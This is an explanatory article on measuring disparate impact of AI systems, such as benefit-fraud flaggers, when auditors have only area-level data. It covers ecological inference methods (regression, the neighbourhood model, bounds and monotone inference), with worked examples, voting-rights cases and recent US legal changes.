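# Auditing AI systems for disparate impact when only area-level data exist

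## What the auditor knows and what is missing

Disparate impact occurs when a practice looks neutral but has worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The term comes from American civil rights law, where the practice was at first a written test or a diploma requirement. Today it may be an AI system that screens job applicants or picks benefit claims for a fraud investigation. To measure its impact, an auditor would like a list of everyone the system dealt with, showing each person's group and outcome. Very often the auditor can't get such a list and has only area-level data, which show how often the system produced a bad outcome in each county, census tract or postcode, and what share of the residents there belong to the group.

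Estimating how individuals or groups fared from area-level data is called ecological inference. It is difficult because a pattern across area averages may not hold between individuals. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

The word "auditor" is used loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) reserves "audit" for an independent evaluation with formal access to the system, such as the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. That definition excludes journalists and researchers who probe a system from outside, though the literature commonly calls their work auditing too. It is mostly these outsiders who end up with area data. Formal access does not always provide individual data on race, because the company may never have recorded it.

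### Measuring a disparate impact

The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives a usable account of the case, though it is hostile to much of the doctrine. The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job success, and both fell more heavily on black applicants and employees. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal employment discrimination law, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

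Most measures of disparate impact start from two rates: the share of the minority group with a given outcome, *b*, and the share of everyone else with that outcome, *w*. The group gap, *D*, is the difference *b* − *w* across the whole population. The common alternative is the ratio *b*/*w*, which is used in the best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies adopted this rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under it, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a firm hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, *D* is −20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.8.

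When the outcome is a rare harm, the ratio between two groups' rates depends heavily on whether one counts the people harmed or the people spared. Suppose a fraud system flags 15% of minority claimants and 10% of the others. Minority claimants are then 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. But the rates of not being flagged are 85% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths test. The difference is 5 percentage points either way. Differences are also better suited to area data, which consist only of averages.

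A gap alone does not decide a Title VII case. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

### The law in late 2026

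An audit of this kind has much less support in US federal law than it had two years ago. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule at the health department. These repeals matter because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce the Title VI effects rules, so when an agency drops its rule, nobody else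 can apply it.

A credit rule of 22 April 2026 also removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the page on equal-credit rules from the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the change took effect on 21 July. Two civil society groups challenged it in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed to delete its discriminatory-effects rules and leave the courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act.

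Employment is different, because Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include disparate impact and an agency cannot repeal a statute. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel instead read the statute narrowly, confining liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also called the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, so the EEOC, the main sponsor of the four-fifths rule, may soon stop backing it. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A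 Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statute applies to a résumé-scoring machine just as it does to a paper test. States also have their own rules, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as strict on lenders.

European Union law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies the term to any apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive covers employment, social protection, education, and goods and services including housing, so it covers a system for detecting benefit fraud.

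### Why the individual records are missing

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, report that many online platforms choose not to collect demographic data when a user opens an account, citing privacy and the risk of misuse. Some, such as LinkedIn, invite users to report their demographics and use the answers for internal audits, but don't share them with outsiders. An outside auditor who buys an advertisement receives only aggregate figures about who saw it. In the few US states that record race in public voter files, auditors can use those files to get the missing data. Other auditors infer race from names and addresses when they have them.

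In other cases the law restricts collecting or using data on race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The AI Act of 2024 added a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. This helps providers more than outside critics. American credit law has long barred most lenders outside the mortgage business from asking applicants their race, on the theory that lenders cannot discriminate by race if they do not know it. Congress ordered a partial exception for small-business loans in 2010, and the CFPB now gives lenders until 1 January 2028 to comply.

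Public bodies hold a lot of individual data but publish totals, usually to protect confidentiality. Even some of those totals may become unavailable. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the EEOC wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to file yearly counts of their workforce by demographic group. The law firm Seyfarth explains that the July vote only began the process of proposing a rule, and employers must still file for now.

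The auditor still has plenty of information about places. The US Census Bureau divides each county into tracts, typically of about 4,000 people, and each tract into block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. Every ten years it counts the population by race and other traits. Between counts it runs the American Community Survey, which goes to roughly 3.5 million addresses a year and also covers income, language, disability and other subjects. For tracts and block groups, the Bureau pools five years of answers, but the figures are still estimates, often with wide margins of error for small groups. The auditor may get outcomes by area from an agency's published counts or a public records request. These are easy to match to the census data by area but impossible to match by person.

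### Four areas and a fraud system

Suppose a city has four areas of 1,000 residents each. An AI system scores every resident once for possible benefit fraud and flags some for investigation. For each area, the auditor knows how many of the 1,000 residents the system flagged and how many of the 1,000 belong to a minority.

| Area | Minority share | Minority residents | Flagged share | Flagged residents |
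|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 6% | 60 |
| 2 | 30% | 300 | 8% | 80 |
| 3 | 60% | 600 | 11% | 110 |
| 4 | 90% | 900 | 14% | 140 |
| City | 47.5% | 1,900 | 9.75% | 390 |

Each row of this table hides a smaller one. For Area 2 it looks like this:

| Area 2 | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority residents | ? | ? | 300 |
| Other residents | ? | ? | 700 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

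The auditor knows the table's row and column totals but none of its four cells. Knowing any one cell would be enough to find the others by subtraction. If 30 of the 80 flagged residents belong to the minority, the system flagged 10% of minority residents and about 7% of the others. If only 15 do, the rates are 5% and about 9%, so the others were flagged at the higher rate. Both possibilities are consistent with the auditor's data. Adding areas does not solve the problem, because each has its own unknown number, which makes four unknowns for the four areas.

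### Areas, people and causes

Audits with data like these tend to conflate three questions. One is whether areas with more minority residents fare worse. The published totals are enough to show that they do in the example, at every step from Area 1 to Area 4. This finding about places may matter in its own right, for instance if investigators concentrate on the areas with the most flags and everyone living there is worse off as a result.

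The group gap *D* measures whether minority residents themselves fare worse, and it depends on the hidden cells. An auditor who writes that the system "flags minority neighbourhoods more than twice as often" has described Areas 1 and 4 correctly. But readers will probably take this as a claim about minority residents, which the table so far neither supports nor refutes.

The auditor also needs to know whether the AI system caused the difference, and even a complete list of individuals would not show that. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that reaches fewer women than men because women cost advertisers more to reach, so the gap may come from the market instead of the platform's algorithm. The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), where nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held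 most of the others. The Court ruled that those percentages were not enough to make a case and required the workers to identify the specific hiring practice that had produced them. Congress rewrote other parts of that ruling in 1991, but the Office of Legal Counsel notes that this requirement survived, and its own opinion would enforce it from the first pleadings onward.

A claim about what an AI system caused must also state the alternative it is compared with. Suppose caseworkers used to flag 18% of minority residents and 8% of others by hand, and the AI system that replaced them flags 14% and 8%. The system has narrowed the gap from 10 points to 6, although minority residents still fare worse. Or suppose a new system raises the rate for minority residents from 5% to 8% in a city where everyone else was already flagged at 8%. The final rates are equal, but the system has made minority residents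 worse off than before. An auditor who sees only the final rates cannot tell whether the system narrowed or widened the gap in the first case, or whether it helped or harmed minority residents in the second.

In the invented city, the system flagged 390 residents, but the auditor does not know how many of them belong to the minority. If the number is 186 or more, the system flagged minority residents at a higher rate than other residents across the city, and if it is 185 or fewer, at a lower rate. The flags are most concentrated where most minority residents live. How much can the auditor infer from that about the number?

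## Why area averages can mislead about groups

The published totals do constrain the missing number, through one line of arithmetic. An area's overall rate is the average of its two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the residents. Write *x*ᵢ for the minority share of area *i*, *y*ᵢ for the share of all its residents whom the system flagged, and *b*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ for the flag rates among its minority residents and its other residents. Then

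*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

This is the accounting identity. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) point out in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that it holds exactly in any data set and requires no assumptions about how people or systems behave. For Area 2, it gives 8% = 0.3*b* + 0.7*w*, which is one equation with two unknowns.

The identity also shows why a pattern across areas is ambiguous. Area 4 has a higher flag rate than Area 1, perhaps because minority residents have a higher rate wherever they live and Area 4 has more of them. Or perhaps people in Area 4 have a higher rate than people of the same group in Area 1. When a difference within a group goes with the group make-up of the area, it is called a contextual effect. This traditional name is slightly misleading, because the neighbours need not cause the difference. Area 4 may be poorer, or its benefits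 office may keep worse records.

### Illiteracy in 1930 and the Wallace vote

The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to answer two questions both from individual data and from area percentages. The first was how race related to illiteracy among the 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16% of black people and just under 3% of white people were illiterate. Among individuals, the correlation between being black and being illiterate was 0.203, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage black and the percentage illiterate was 0.773, and across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions it was 0.946.

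Those area figures at least have the right sign, but the sign reverses in Robinson's second question, on birthplace and illiteracy. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, an individual correlation of +0.118. Yet the correlation was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions, which wrongly suggests that immigrants were more literate. Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995) explain in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that most immigrants had settled in northern urban states with better public schools, where illiteracy among everyone else was low.

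Robinson traced the failure to the hidden cells, which determine the individual correlation but not the area percentages. He also explained why the correlation grew with the size of the areas. Merging small areas averages away much of the variation between people, and in his formula this usually outweighs the other effects. An auditor who moves from census tracts to counties may therefore see a stronger correlation even though the AI system's decisions have not changed.

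He concluded that area correlations cannot stand in for individual ones, and he conceded that this cast doubt on a number of important studies. His conclusion was about correlations, but in most later work researchers have tried to estimate each group's rate and to determine what assumptions that requires.

Area averages can also mislead about how groups vote. In 1968 George Wallace ran for president on the most segregationist platform of the candidates and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Kuriwaki and McCartan plot his votes in each county, as a share of the voting-age population, against the Black share of that population. In South Carolina, Wallace's share was lower in counties with a larger Black share, as expected. In North Carolina it was higher. Taken at face value, the North Carolina plot suggests that Black voters favoured Wallace more than other voters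 did.

In the 1968 presidential election, George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties where more residents were Black. Yet in an academic survey of that election, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederacy reported voting for him. His extra votes in those counties came from white people, who supported him more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black. Observers at the time put this down to a white reaction against the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

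The plots alone don't show that one state's pattern is misleading and the other's is roughly right. Only the survey shows this, because it has data on individuals. A fraud system could also produce the North Carolina pattern. If it raised the score of every address with many past investigations nearby, and past investigators had concentrated on minority areas, residents of those areas who aren't minorities would also receive high scores.

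### Two estimates from the same totals

The simplest way to get from areas to groups is to assume that each group has the same rate everywhere. The accounting identity then becomes a straight line, *y* = *w* + (*b* − *w*)*x*. The auditor fits a line to the area data and reads it at a minority share of 0% to get *w* and at 100% to get *b*. This is ecological regression, which Leo Goodman set out in 1953. The estimated gap is the slope of the line:

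regression gap = Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*x*)

The covariance in the numerator measures how flag rates and minority shares vary together across areas, and the variance in the denominator measures how much minority shares differ. Both weight areas by population. In the invented city, the four areas fall exactly on a line that starts at a 5% flag rate when the minority share is zero and rises one percentage point for every ten points of minority share. Ecological regression therefore estimates a flag rate of 15% for minority residents and 5% for other residents, a gap of 10 percentage points. Both estimates are extrapolations because no area consists entirely of one group.

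David Freedman and colleagues proposed a rival in 1991, the neighbourhood model, which gives every resident the average outcome of the area, whatever their group. With *n*ᵢ for the number of residents, the two estimates are

minority rate = Σ *n*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

other rate = Σ *n*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)

Area 1 has 100 minority residents and a flag rate of 6%, so under the model 6 of them are flagged. The other three areas add 24, 66 and 126, for a total of 222 of the 1,900 minority residents, or 11.7%. The remaining 168 flags fall on the 2,100 other residents, or 8.0%. The 3.7-point gap in the model comes entirely from where people live.

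The two answers look like independent readings of the data, but they have a fixed relation. Subtract the second neighbourhood formula from the first, write *x̄* for the minority share of the whole city, and the result simplifies to Cov(*x*, *y*) / *x̄*(1 − *x̄*). The numerator is the same as in the regression gap. Only the denominator differs, so

neighbourhood gap = γ × regression gap, where γ = Var(*x*) / *x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

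Gamma is the segregation ratio, the share of the variation in group membership that lies between areas. It runs from 0, when all areas have the same make-up, to 1, when the groups live completely apart. In the city it is 0.0919 / 0.2494, or 0.368, and multiplying that by 10 points gives the 3.7. Gamma is also the difference between the minority share of the average minority resident's area, 66.8%, and that of the average other resident's area, 30.0%.

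Gamma is usually smaller when areas are larger. If the city published only combined figures for Areas 1 and 2 and for Areas 3 and 4, gamma would fall to 0.303 and the neighbourhood gap to 3.0 points, while the regression gap would stay at 10 points. The two estimates can differ much more in real county data. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) examines Covid-19 vaccination by political party in the United States. For the same counties, the neighbourhood model gives rates of 61% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while ecological regression gives 81% and 33%.

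### What each estimate assumes

Elzayn and colleagues derive the exact error of both methods. For the neighbourhood model, start with the individuals. The true gap *D* equals the covariance between group membership and outcome across all residents, divided by *x̄*(1 − *x̄*). That covariance has a part that lies between areas and a part that lies within them. The part between areas, after the division, is the neighbourhood gap. The rest is an average of the within-area gaps, the differences between groups living in the same area. Their result therefore rearranges to

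*D* = γ × (regression gap) + (1 − γ) × (average within-area gap)

The average weights each area by *n*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ), so large and evenly mixed areas count most. The neighbourhood model includes only the first term. It is correct exactly when the average within-area gap is zero, which can be true even if minority residents fare worse than their neighbours in some areas and better in others. If they fare worse on average, the model understates the harm.

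Ecological regression goes wrong for a different reason. Flag rates can rise with an area's minority share because the area contains more minority residents, which contributes *D* to the slope. They can also rise because people of the same group fare worse in such areas, and the slope absorbs that as well:

regression gap = *D* + *c*

Here *c* is the contextual effect: the covariance between outcome and area minority share among people of the same group, averaged over the two groups and divided by Var(*x*). Regression is correct exactly when *c* is zero. This condition is weaker than requiring constant rates, since a rise in one group's rate can cancel a fall in the other's. Elzayn and colleagues note that it is also weaker than the condition usually given in the literature. Goodman himself warned against assuming that rates are constant.

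Both methods can be right only if *D* = γ*D*, which requires either *D* = 0 or γ = 1. In the first case, the groups fare equally across the city. In the second, they live completely apart, so the area data are already group data. In the invented city the slope is not zero and the areas are mixed, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false. An auditor should not be reassured if the two methods roughly agree, because segregation alone determines the ratio of their answers, whatever the outcomes are.

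Ansolabehere and Rivers applied regression and the neighbourhood model to Robinson's state data. For race, the estimated illiteracy gap was 25 percentage points with regression and 4 with the neighbourhood model, while the true gap was 14. Illiteracy among black people was much higher in the southern states, where most of them lived, and regression counted that contextual effect as part of the racial gap. For foreign birth, both methods got the sign of the gap wrong, and regression produced a negative illiteracy rate for immigrants.

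Impossible figures of this kind tend to turn up for the smaller group, which is usually the one an audit is about. The regression line always reproduces the overall average, so if the estimated rate for one group is too high, the estimate for the other is too low, and the sizes of the two errors are inversely proportional to the sizes of the groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, the error in its estimated rate is nine times the error for everyone else.

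### A reversal

The number of flagged minority residents determines the city-wide gap, so each method is in effect a guess at that number. Regression implies 285, and the neighbourhood model implies 222. The table shows one possible set of hidden cells for each estimate, and a third set in which the gap changes sign.

| | All flagged residents | Minority flagged, regression | Minority flagged, neighbourhood model | Minority flagged, reversal |
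|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 60 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Area 2 | 80 | 45 | 24 | 15 |
| Area 3 | 110 | 90 | 66 | 48 |
| Area 4 | 140 | 135 | 126 | 108 |
| City | 390 | 285 | 222 | 171 |
| Minority rate | | 15.0% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Other rate | | 5.0% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Gap in points | | +10.0 | +3.7 | −1.4 |

In the last column, the system flags minority residents less often than their neighbours in every area. The rates are 0% and 6.7% in Area 1, and 12% and 32% in Area 4. But both groups' rates rise steeply with the minority share, so the areas with the most minority residents still have the most flags. The average within-area gap is −8.1 points, and the formula gives 0.368 × 10 + 0.632 × (−8.1), or −1.4. The contextual effect is 11.4 points, more than the entire slope.

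An auditor might reasonably find the third version far-fetched. A flag rate of 32% among the 100 other residents of Area 4 would need some explanation, such as a system that penalises both the address and a type of income more common among them. But that doubt comes from the auditor's beliefs about the system, and the area totals don't add to it. The fit of the regression can't be used to choose between the versions either, because the line passes exactly through all four points in each of them.

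The difference affects how to repair the system as well as where to place blame. In the neighbourhood version, neighbours have the same flag rate whatever their group, so an engineer would first look at how the system uses location. In the regression version, people in the same group have the same flag rate wherever they live, so the engineer would look for a cause in the characteristics of individuals.

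### Ecological regression in the voting-rights courts

American courts have dealt with this problem for forty years, because ballots are secret. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting practices that result in denying or abridging the right to vote on account of race. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains that the Supreme Court had read Section 2 to require, in some circumstances, districts in which a minority forms the majority of voters. *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) set three preconditions for claiming that such a district is required. The minority must be numerous and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, its members must vote cohesively, and the majority must vote as a bloc that usually defeats the minority's preferred candidate.

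Two of those preconditions concern how groups voted, which nobody can look up. In *Gingles* the plaintiffs' expert, the political scientist Bernard Grofman, estimated this using ecological regression and a comparison of precincts that were almost entirely one race. The courts accepted the analysis, and ecological regression became ordinary evidence in these cases.

The choice of method can change the conclusion, as it did for a small 1982 election in which a black candidate ran for auditor of Lee County, South Carolina. Regression on the 24 precincts puts support for the candidate at 67% among black voters and 2% among white voters, an extreme division. The neighbourhood model puts it at 40% and 28%. Ansolabehere and Rivers thought both estimates were wrong. They reasoned that white voters in mostly black precincts were probably more willing than other white voters to vote for a black candidate,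 which would inflate the regression gap of 65 points. With rough limits on the size of that effect, they put the true gap between 20 and 52 points. A 52-point gap would still mean strongly polarised voting, but a 20-point gap would be much weaker evidence of it.

Freedman, Stephen Klein and Jerome Sacks had criticized the courts' reliance on regression in 1991. According to Ansolabehere and Rivers, the three argued that aggregate data cannot show whether the regression or the neighbourhood estimate is closer to the truth. They built a variant of the neighbourhood model that uses the regression line's predictions as the area rates. This variant fits the precinct data exactly as well as regression does but still gives the neighbourhood model's smaller gap. Grofman and the historian Allan Lichtman both published replies.

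Freedman and colleagues were right about the mathematics. It is harder to say whether the courts were wrong, because a court may have other evidence. If surveys and nearly all-black or all-white precincts suggest that black and white voters behave differently, it is hard to believe that those in the same precinct behave alike. For an AI system, the neighbourhood model may fit better. If a fraud model scores people mainly by address, the assumption that groups in the same area have similar outcomes is close to true by design, and regression would exaggerate the gap between groups. In an AI audit, unlike a voting case, somebody usually holds the individual outcomes, even if the auditor can't obtain them.

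Courts and experts still use these methods, and Kuriwaki and McCartan (July 2026) describe ecological inference as widely used in Voting Rights Act cases. But on 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court changed what plaintiffs must prove with it. The Court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana map with a second majority-black district, and kept the *Gingles* framework in what it called an updated form. Plaintiffs must now control for party affiliation and show racial bloc voting that it cannot explain. In the Louisiana litigation, evidence that black and white voters consistently supported different candidates failed because it did not control for party.

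Some scholars had deliberately left out control variables because they understood the rulings of the late 1980s to mean that only the existence of polarised voting mattered, whatever its causes. A regression of votes on race alone is now insufficient, even if its estimate is perfect. Adding party makes the inference harder because the expert must estimate how black and white supporters of the same party voted, which leaves more unknown vote counts in each precinct. Where race and party nearly coincide, there are few black and white voters of the same party to compare. Justice Kagan objects in her dissent, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, that the new requirements exploit this link between race and party.

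The majority also limited liability to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, much as the Office of Legal Counsel did for employment law two months later. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* soon wiped out a victory for Black Mississippians that was supposed to bring special elections to the state's supreme court under fairer maps. An election law expert cited in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) after the November midterms thinks the results may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact, but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

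## What area totals prove, and what a sign assumption adds

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis explained how to find the limits that area totals place on the hidden cells. Their method of bounds gives the lowest and highest values of a quantity consistent with the data, without assuming anything about how people or systems behave.

### The bounds for one area

Area 4 has 900 minority residents, 100 other residents and 140 flags. If the system flagged all 100 of the others, it must also have flagged 40 minority residents. If it flagged none of the others, all 140 flags went to minority residents. The minority flag rate in Area 4 therefore lies between 40/900, or 4.4%, and 140/900, or 15.6%. The rate among the others could be anything from 0% to 100%.

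The same reasoning works in any area. In the notation of the accounting identity, the limits on the minority rate are

max(0, *y*ᵢ − (1 − *x*ᵢ)) / *x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ ≤ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / *x*ᵢ

The left side counts the flags left over after every non-minority resident has one. The right side holds because minority residents cannot have more flags than the area's total, or more than one each. Exchanging *x*ᵢ and 1 − *x*ᵢ gives the limits for non-minority residents. Because the total number of flags is fixed, one group's rate is highest when the other's is lowest.

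The bounds can be tight for one group and useless for the other. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) repeats Duncan and Davis's example of the 409,853 employed women of Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Even if every nonwhite woman was a domestic worker, at least 6,073 white women must have been too, and at most all 33,674 domestic workers were white. The rate among white women therefore lay between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the rate among nonwhite women could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

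### The bounds for the city

The totals don't link the hidden number in one area to the hidden number in another. Every area could be at its lowest value at once, or at its highest, so the auditor can add up the lowest values to get the overall minimum and the highest values to get the overall maximum.

| | Flagged residents | Fewest minority flagged | Most minority flagged | Minority rate | Other rate |
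|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0–60% | 0–6.7% |
| Area 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0–26.7% | 0–11.4% |
| Area 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0–18.3% | 0–27.5% |
| Area 4 | 140 | 40 | 140 | 4.4–15.6% | 0–100% |
| City | 390 | 40 | 390 | 2.1–20.5% | 0–16.7% |

If minority residents received 40 of the 390 flags, the group gap is 2.1% minus 16.7%, or −14.6 points. If they received all 390, it is +20.5 points. Every number of flags in between is also possible, so the totals alone do not show which group fares worse, and narrowing the range requires an assumption or more data.

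If the auditor had only the city-wide total of 390, the gap would lie between −18.6 and +20.5 points. The breakdown into four areas narrows that range by only four points, all because of the 40 flags in Area 4. Merging Areas 3 and 4 would undo this narrowing, since the merged area would have 500 other residents and only 250 flags. Splitting areas can narrow the bounds but never widen them, so an auditor should ask for totals for the smallest areas the agency will release. Adding more areas of the same kind would not help, because the problem, which Cho and Manski call one of identification, comes from the type of data and not the amount.

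They also argue that wide bounds are useful. Researchers who disagree about every assumption must still agree on the bounds, and comparing the bounds with a precise estimate shows how much of the precision comes from assumptions. In the city, the 10 points from regression and the 3.7 from the neighbourhood model both lie inside the bounds, so both are arithmetically possible. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood estimate always lies inside, because area totals can never rule out that groups within an area have the same average outcome. The regression estimate can fall outside, especially when areas have similar group make-up.

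### When the bounds are narrow

Elzayn and colleagues also give a formula for the width of the bounds on the gap:

width = average of min(*x*ᵢ, 1 − *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, 1 − *y*ᵢ) / *x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

For each area, the auditor takes the smallest of four shares: minority residents, other residents, flagged residents and unflagged residents. The auditor then averages these smallest shares across areas, weighting by population. In the city they are 6%, 8%, 11% and 10%, which average 8.75%. Dividing that average by 0.2494 gives 35.1 points, the distance from −14.6 to +20.5.

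Segregation narrows the bounds because it makes one of the two groups small in each area, but it has to be extreme before the totals prove much. Suppose the city instead had two areas of 2,000 residents each, with flag rates of 6% and 14% and minority shares of 5% and 95%. Gamma would be 0.81, far above the original city's 0.37, but the gap could still be anywhere from −2 to +18 points. With minority shares of 3% and 97%, the range would be +2 to +14 points, and the totals alone would prove that minority residents fare worse.

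Flag rates near 0% or 100% also narrow the bounds. If the system flagged only a tenth as many people in each of the original areas, 39 in all, the gap would have to lie between −1.9 and +2.1 percentage points. The gap would be small, but the 39 people could all belong to the minority, or none of them could. For a rare but serious harm, the auditor most wants to know how many of the people flagged belong to the minority.

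In the limiting case, everyone in an area has the same outcome. For example, a company's software might offer a service in some postcodes and not in others, so that every area's rate is either 0% or 100%. The totals then determine all the hidden cells, and the bounds shrink to a single number. The neighbourhood model gives the same number, but regression generally does not unless the groups live completely apart.

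### Assuming a direction

Most systems treat people in the same area differently, so most auditors will need an assumption. Regression and the neighbourhood model each assume that something is exactly zero. Elzayn and colleagues propose monotone ecological inference, which assumes only the direction of a difference. It uses the two quantities behind the errors of the older methods, the average within-area gap and the contextual effect *c*. Combining the two error formulas gives

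*D* = (average within-area gap) + γ/(1 − γ) × *c*

If minority residents fare worse on average than their neighbours (the within-area gap), the neighbourhood estimate is a lower bound on *D*; if they fare better, it is an upper bound. Regression estimates *D* + *c*, where *c* is the contextual effect. If people of the same group fare worse where the minority share is higher, *c* is positive and regression gives an upper bound; if they fare better there, it gives a lower bound. In each case the plain bounds still give the other end of the range.

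| Assumption about the city | Group gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | −14.6 to +20.5 |
| Within-area gap zero or positive | +3.7 to +20.5 |
| Within-area gap zero or negative | −14.6 to +3.7 |
| Contextual effect zero or positive | −14.6 to +10.0 |
| Contextual effect zero or negative | +10.0 to +20.5 |
| Both share a sign | +3.7 to +10.0 |

The assumption in the last row requires the least knowledge of direction. The auditor assumes that the within-area gap and the contextual effect have the same sign, without having to know which. Elzayn and colleagues call this contextual reinforcement. If both were negative, *D* would have to be at most 3.7 and at least 10, which is impossible, so both must be positive or zero. Between 222 and 285 of the flagged residents then belong to the minority, above the 186 at which the minority rate overtakes the other. Under this assumption, the slope across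 areas always has the same sign as the group gap, so the slope gives the gap's direction.

The shared-sign assumption is a strong one. The estimates of 3.7 and 10 divide the plain bounds into three ranges. Below 3.7, the within-area gap is negative and the contextual effect is positive. Above 10, the gap is positive and the effect is negative. The signs agree only between the two estimates, so assuming a shared sign amounts to assuming that the true value lies there.

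An auditor who only wants to show that minority residents fare worse can make a weaker assumption than a shared sign. Assuming a within-area gap of zero or more is enough, and even that is stronger than necessary. The group gap stays positive unless the system flags minority residents at a rate more than 5.8 points below that of their neighbours, on average. Anyone disputing the audit's conclusion would have to argue for an advantage of that size, which is large in a city where the system flags 9.75% of all residents.

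### Vaccination by party

Elzayn and colleagues apply the method to Covid-19 vaccination, where regression and the neighbourhood model gave very different estimates. For each of 3,115 US counties, they have the share of residents with at least one dose by the end of 2021 and the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. The gap they want to estimate is the vaccination rate of Republican voters minus that of Democratic and third-party voters.

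Vaccination rates are clearly lower in counties with a larger Republican vote. But the plain bounds on the gap in vaccination rates between the two groups of voters run from −77.4 to +52.8 points, so data from 3,115 counties are not enough to prove which group had the higher rate.

The researchers defend a negative within-county gap by pointing out that Republicans and Democrats who live near each other follow different news sources, and that prominent Republican politicians were more likely to play down the virus or express anti-vaccination beliefs. They support a negative contextual effect by noting that Republican counties tend to be poorer and more rural, with less access to health services. They also give reasons to expect the two signs to match, whether positive or negative. People are influenced by the health behaviour of those around them, and they elect the officials who set local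 vaccine rules. If one party's voters are reluctant, both mechanisms lower the vaccination rate for everyone in counties where that party is strong.

The researchers then checked the signs against individual records by matching party registration in a national voter file to vaccination status in electronic health records. The matched data covered about 1.3 million registered Republicans and Democrats in 2,576 counties. Both signs were negative. Among people in counties with similar vote shares, Republicans had lower vaccination rates than Democrats, and within each party, rates fell as the county's Republican share rose.

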